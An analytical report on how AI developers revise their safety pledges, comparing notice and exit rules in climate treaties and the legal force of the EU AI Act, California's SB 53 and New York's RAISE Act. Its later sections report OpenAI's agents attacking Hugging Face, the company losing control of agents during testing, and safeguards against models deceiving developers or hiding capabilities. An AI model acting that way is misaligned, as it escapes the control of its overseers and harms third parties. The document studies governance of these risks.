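OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how much can change in one update. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI's changelog described as having no operational role in its work. The old ceiling applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change may have been partly one of wording. If OpenAI had given notice, outsiders could have asked about this before it removed the ceiling.

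OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is closer to the temporary escape that Rosendorff and Milner recommend, because using it burdens OpenAI with public disclosure. But the clause has no end date. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to stay ahead of them but would not have to return to its own original level of safeguards.

### What a year's notice would have changed

Suppose Anthropic's policy had required a year's notice for every change, as the climate treaties do for withdrawal.

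| Date | What happened | With a year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the rewrite, which takes effect at once | The May 2025 policy stays in force |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Four further revisions take effect | They wait until April to July 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated AI research | The May 2025 thresholds still apply |
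| 24 February 2027 | – | The rewrite takes effect |

Under the older policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out the entry-level research threshold before it rewrote the policy, and it would probably have had to treat the more capable models that followed as having crossed it. The older policy would then have required a written case about those models' risks, a requirement that the rewrite dropped.

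The older policy also had harsher consequences. If Anthropic could provide neither the safeguards a model required nor equally good temporary measures, it had to take the model out of use. If the missing safeguards were meant to prevent theft, it had to delete the model's weights and pause training any model at least as capable.

A pause would still have been far from certain. Anthropic's existing security might have been enough for the entry-level threshold, and the company might have used its marginal-risk clause to lower its requirements. The older policy also set a higher research threshold, roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute in one year. Anthropic used a different measure in November, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have crossed that threshold.

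The most certain effect is that staff and governments would have had a year to respond while the pledge was still in force. People who had joined the company partly because of the pledge could have used that time to argue for keeping it, or to leave.

A notice rule is also easy to evade if the company can delete it. Anthropic's board could remove a notice clause one day and rewrite the rest of the policy the next. Canada could not change Kyoto's notice rule, Article 27, on its own. A developer could apply the notice period to the notice clause too, but nobody outside the company could enforce that promise either.

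### A proposed exit rule for an AI treaty

Finke mainly discusses a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Members might want to end the limit because it had achieved its purpose, or because one of them wanted to leave early. None of the treaties in the survey defines when its purpose has been achieved. An AI treaty would need such a definition, because keeping the limit after the danger had passed would needlessly give up the benefits of better AI.

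Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and progress in safety research tracks the danger better but is harder to verify. The proposal therefore combines several elements:

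- The treaty lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit.
- If members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it.
- A member may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

The fastest anyone has built a data centre for the most advanced AI is about four months. With a four-month notice period, members could leave the treaty in time to stay ahead if a country outside it began to build one. That notice period is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

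If the Paris Agreement had required only four months' notice and no initial wait, the United States could have left by October 2017 and stayed out for about 40 months instead of 107 days. An initial wait might therefore be worth adding to an AI safety pledge, although it would also keep members bound if a developer outside the pledge really did catch up.

If Kyoto had allowed withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, Canada's exit would have been harder to justify, since its emissions had been above its target for years. But the departing government usually judges for itself whether its reason qualifies. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The requirement would probably make governments explain why they are leaving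 without preventing them from doing so.

The five-year term in Finke's proposal resembles Kyoto's first period, after which several countries declined new targets. A member could end the limit by refusing to agree to anything. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would remove this veto. AI developers that expected the treaty to expire could also spend its last months preparing to expand.

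### Whether long notice suits a fast-changing technology

Developers can reasonably object that a year's notice would leave them with outdated rules. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. It announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as the first model to reach that level. If OpenAI had been required to give a year's notice, the new rules could not have applied until August 2027.

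Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Its new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI applied it to all of Astra's work with software tools from 7 August, 11 days before announcing it.

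This objection applies to stronger safeguards, which a notice rule can exempt. A developer could tighten its commitments at once but give notice before loosening them. Some changes do both, and a redefined threshold can be hard to classify. The developer could treat doubtful cases as loosening or let an outside evaluator decide.

The notice period for loosening a commitment could also be much shorter than a year. METR's review of Anthropic's August report took twelve weeks, so 90 days would allow time for one outside review. A 90-day notice period would have delayed the date Anthropic's rewrite took effect from 24 February to 25 May 2026. If progress became twice as fast, as in the earlier example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute would grow 81-fold during a year's notice and about threefold in 90 days.

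A developer may still need to loosen a commitment urgently, for example if a safeguard blocks work on a serious security flaw. It could suspend the safeguard at once, announce this the same day and restore it after a month unless an outside evaluator agreed to an extension. Suspension would need to be burdensome enough that the company did not use it for ordinary commercial reasons.

Treaty scholarship suggests that developers would promise somewhat less if they had to give notice before leaving a commitment, but 90 days' notice is a small restriction compared with the years for which Kyoto bound its members. A greater danger is that some developers would quietly stop keeping a commitment while leaving its text unchanged, as many companies did with their emission targets. Notice periods would therefore work best for promises that outsiders can already check.

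## What changes when a pledge is backed by law

Once a pledge becomes law, a company can no longer change it on its own. One large study found that countries emit less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output after they pass climate laws, although countries that already want to cut emissions may also pass more of them. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state specifies how safe a model must be. European Union law comes closer to doing so and allows much larger fines.

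### Penalties between countries and penalties within them

A pledge can be enforced between countries or through domestic law. Under Kyoto, countries agreed to penalise one another for missing targets, but a country could escape the penalty by refusing a new target. A government can also turn its pledge into domestic law and fine companies that break it. A power company cannot refuse a legal emission limit the way Japan refused a second Kyoto target, so it has to obey, pay the fine, close, move abroad or persuade politicians to change the law.

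Politicians sometimes repeal the laws that back a pledge, as Canada did with its Kyoto act in 2012 and Australia did with its carbon-pricing law in 2014. But each repeal needed a public vote in parliament, while an AI developer's board or managers can loosen its safety policy themselves.

### How the European Union passed its promises on to companies

The European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005, three years before Kyoto's first period began. It covered about 11,000 power stations and factories, which produced roughly 40 per cent of the Union's emissions. Every year each site must hand over one allowance for every tonne it has emitted. Since 2008 a company that falls short has had to pay €100 for each missing allowance and still supply the allowance the following year. A power station that emits 1 million tonnes but has only 900,000 allowances pays €10 million and still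 owes 100,000 allowances. Kyoto also carried a country's shortfall into the next period, but it imposed no fines.

An enforceable limit can still be loose. Governments in the EU's emissions trading system handed out so many allowances for 2005–2007 that the price fell almost to zero, and companies could comply without changing anything. Later limits were tighter. The political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the system had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of total emissions, even though allowances were cheap for most of that time.

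For transport, buildings and farming, the European Union gave each member country a yearly emissions limit. If a country exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes, its limit for the next year fell by 10.8 million tonnes. This resembles Kyoto's deduction, except that a member country cannot refuse the next limit without leaving the Union.

The European Union made its 2030 target legally binding, which the Paris Agreement had not done. The Union's 2021 climate law requires net emissions to fall 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, as it had pledged under Paris, and to reach zero by 2050. The Union then tightened the emissions limit on power stations and factories to match.

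### What national climate laws did to emissions

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, studied 1,092 laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They counted government orders and strategies as laws, as well as acts of parliament. For each country and year, they compared emissions per unit of economic output with the number of laws already in place.

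The method accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as how sunny they are, and for worldwide trends, such as cheaper solar panels. It also adjusts for income, the business cycle, temperature and the quality of legal institutions. It then tests whether a country's emissions fell faster after it passed a law than these factors would predict.

Each law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 0.78 per cent in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. On these figures, a country with three recent laws and five older ones would emit about 11 per cent less than it would with none.

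| Type of law or country | Long-term effect of one law on CO₂ per unit of output |
|---|---|
| All laws | 1.79% lower |
| Acts of parliament | 2.5% lower |
| Government orders and strategies | No significant effect |
| Any law, in a country with very strong rule of law | 2.4% lower |
| Any law, in a country with very weak rule of law | 0.3% lower |

Together, the laws lowered world carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by an estimated 5.9 billion tonnes, about 15 per cent. That offset only about a third of the growth in emissions since 1999. According to a later estimate, reproduced in climatechange.ie's *G7 climate laws ‘cut emissions by 1.3bn tonnes in 2019’*, climate policy caused most of the 1.5-billion-tonne fall in G7 emissions between 1999 and 2019. The later estimate uses the same model, so it does not independently confirm the first.

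The main weakness of Eskander and Fankhauser's study, as of the Kyoto studies, is that the countries that pass climate laws tend to be those already willing to cut emissions. They themselves describe laws as codifying a country's ambitions. Their method controls for fixed differences between countries, but not for shifts in political mood. Suppose voters turn against coal in 2008, and the new government passes a climate act in 2009 while power companies, expecting hostility, close their oldest plants. Emissions fall after the act, and the model counts all of the closures as an effect of the act.

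The same problem affects the most interesting result in the table. Acts of parliament may work better because courts enforce them and later governments find them harder to reverse. But a parliament may pass an act only when support for cutting emissions is already broad. The study also gives equal weight to every law, from a carbon tax to a minor efficiency rule. It measures emissions within each country, so it could miss emissions from factories that moved abroad.

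The weaker documents had no measurable effect, which is striking even given these doubts. Many were mainly aspirational, as AI safety pledges often are.

### What three AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause widespread harm. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

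California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first American law to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but the governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

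| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Changes to the framework | Send each update to the AI Office, with a changelog giving reasons | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Much as in California |
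| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

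Both American laws apply their framework rules to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a very large model. In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the law.

As Zhu points out, neither the European nor the Californian rules require a developer to list every commitment it has changed. A developer can therefore still drop a promise without announcing it.

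### Following a plan and being safe

SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow the safety framework it has written. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model for weapons risks before release, and another promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate. Both then release a model without outside testing. The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the two models may be equally dangerous. The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and security, but the company decides where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the safeguards.

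Legislators in both states had considered going further. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under either rule, a court could have found a developer at fault even if the developer had followed its own plan.

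The European rules fall between these two approaches. Developers still set the level of risk they consider acceptable, and under the Code they promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. But the Act requires them to reduce systemic risks, so a regulator can reject a plan as inadequate. The European Commission can order stronger safeguards or take a model off the market. The law sets no numerical limit on risk, and nobody will know how demanding the duty is until regulators or courts decide some cases.

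The fines differ even more. A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe up to €300 million under the European law. In California it could owe $1 million for a violation, which is less than an hour's revenue. If releasing a model early would earn the company an extra $20 million but carry a one in four chance of the full fine, the expected fine would be $250,000 in California and €75 million in Europe. Several violations could add up, and being found in violation would also bring bad publicity. Still, the Californian fine alone would rarely give a leading developer enough reason to delay a major model.

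### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

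OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also doubted that the company could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones, supported by its internal experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the framework ambiguous.

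Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a company can benefit from its own vague drafting. The attorney general's office, the only body that can seek fines under the law, would not say whether it was investigating. The episode did at least force OpenAI to explain publicly how it interpreted its promise. Before January 2026, an unconvincing explanation would have carried no risk of a fine under this law.

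### Two lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The California Attorney General sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its cover. An unfair-competition claim can be based on a breach of another law, so the case could also test SB 53.

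The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the investigation by handing over little more than public information and redacted messages. The article includes no response from OpenAI, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

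Even where no AI law exists, a company that tells customers it has a safeguard it lacks may be committing unlawful deception. A precise pledge can therefore gain some legal force as soon as a company publishes it.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go very badly. It also quotes Anthropic's November share-sale filing on the possible scale of a catastrophe. Such suits give companies another reason to say little about danger, although hiding a known danger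 from investors is also legally risky.

### Whether legal duties weaken promises

If a law punishes companies for breaking their pledges but not for making unambitious ones, they have a reason to promise less. Barrett made a similar point about treaties, and results from the Singapore experiment weakly support it.

Events since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 seem to fit this pattern. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. In May, OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties, three months after the Midas Project cited the company's Preparedness Framework in accusing it of breaking the law.

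But Anthropic had also separated its legally required promises from its voluntary ones before the law took effect. Zhu found that it has maintained a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and that the framework's promise to explain changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. If California judges Anthropic by that framework, the company had little legal reason to weaken its older safety policy. Anthropic gave other reasons for the February rewrite. The escape clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also predate SB 53, so companies evidently loosen their promises even without such a law.

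The more lasting effect may be that companies split their commitments between two documents. A company can keep its ambitious promises in a policy it treats as voluntary and put only the legal minimum in the one it files. A regulator may then find the ambitious promises harder to enforce. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the compliance document has become weaker. Anthropic's changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website.

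A better test would compare developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. If the law leads companies to weaken their promises, the larger companies' frameworks should have loosened more after January 2026, but there are probably too few companies near the threshold for a reliable answer. The European rules offer another comparison, because companies have much less to gain from a weak framework when a regulator can reject it.

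### Whether pledges prepare the way for law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as trial runs for legislation, and climate policy offers some evidence for this. The 2009 Copenhagen conference ended in a list of non-binding pledges, yet governments passed more climate laws in 2009–2013 than in any earlier period, over 120 a year. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018) finds that the negotiations strongly influenced this spread. By then more than two-thirds of world emissions came from countries with a climate law or strategy. That total includes strategies, though, and Eskander and Fankhauser found no significant effect from documents that parliaments had not passed.

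In AI, the pledges clearly influenced the content of the laws. SB 53 requires much of what the Seoul signatories had already promised. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a committee added capability thresholds to the bill in mid-2025, when most leading developers already had their own. Lawmakers would have found it harder to require a kind of document that nobody had yet written.

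There is less evidence that pledges made legislation more likely. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's rules for powerful models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Companies with safety frameworks did not necessarily welcome laws about them. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Critics of pledges fear that companies will offer voluntary commitments as a substitute for new legal duties, as OpenAI did here.

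OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would fill a gap in SB 53, which generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) noted that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. The accident seems to have changed OpenAI's position more than three years of pledges had, whatever the company's motive.

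The critics' best recent example is the federal debate that September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on the 15th OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would have required leading developers to host outside evaluators. Congress did not pass it that month. On the 29th, OpenAI and its rivals signed the White House accord, which created no legal duty. Politicians who wanted to avoid legislating could now cite the accord as a reason.

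That does not show the accord stopped the bill. Congress rarely passes a major law within two weeks, and Rubio-Licht notes that the Trump administration had already made clear that it did not share the industry's view of the risks. Even without the accord, Congress would most likely not have passed a federal law that autumn. The case that the accord delayed legislation would be stronger if legislators who had supported the bill withdrew their support and gave the accord as their reason.

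The bill might not have achieved much by itself either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also sets measurement standards and makes companies fix the faults testers find. SB 53 does neither, and of the three AI laws only the European one lets a regulator order a developer to make a model safer.
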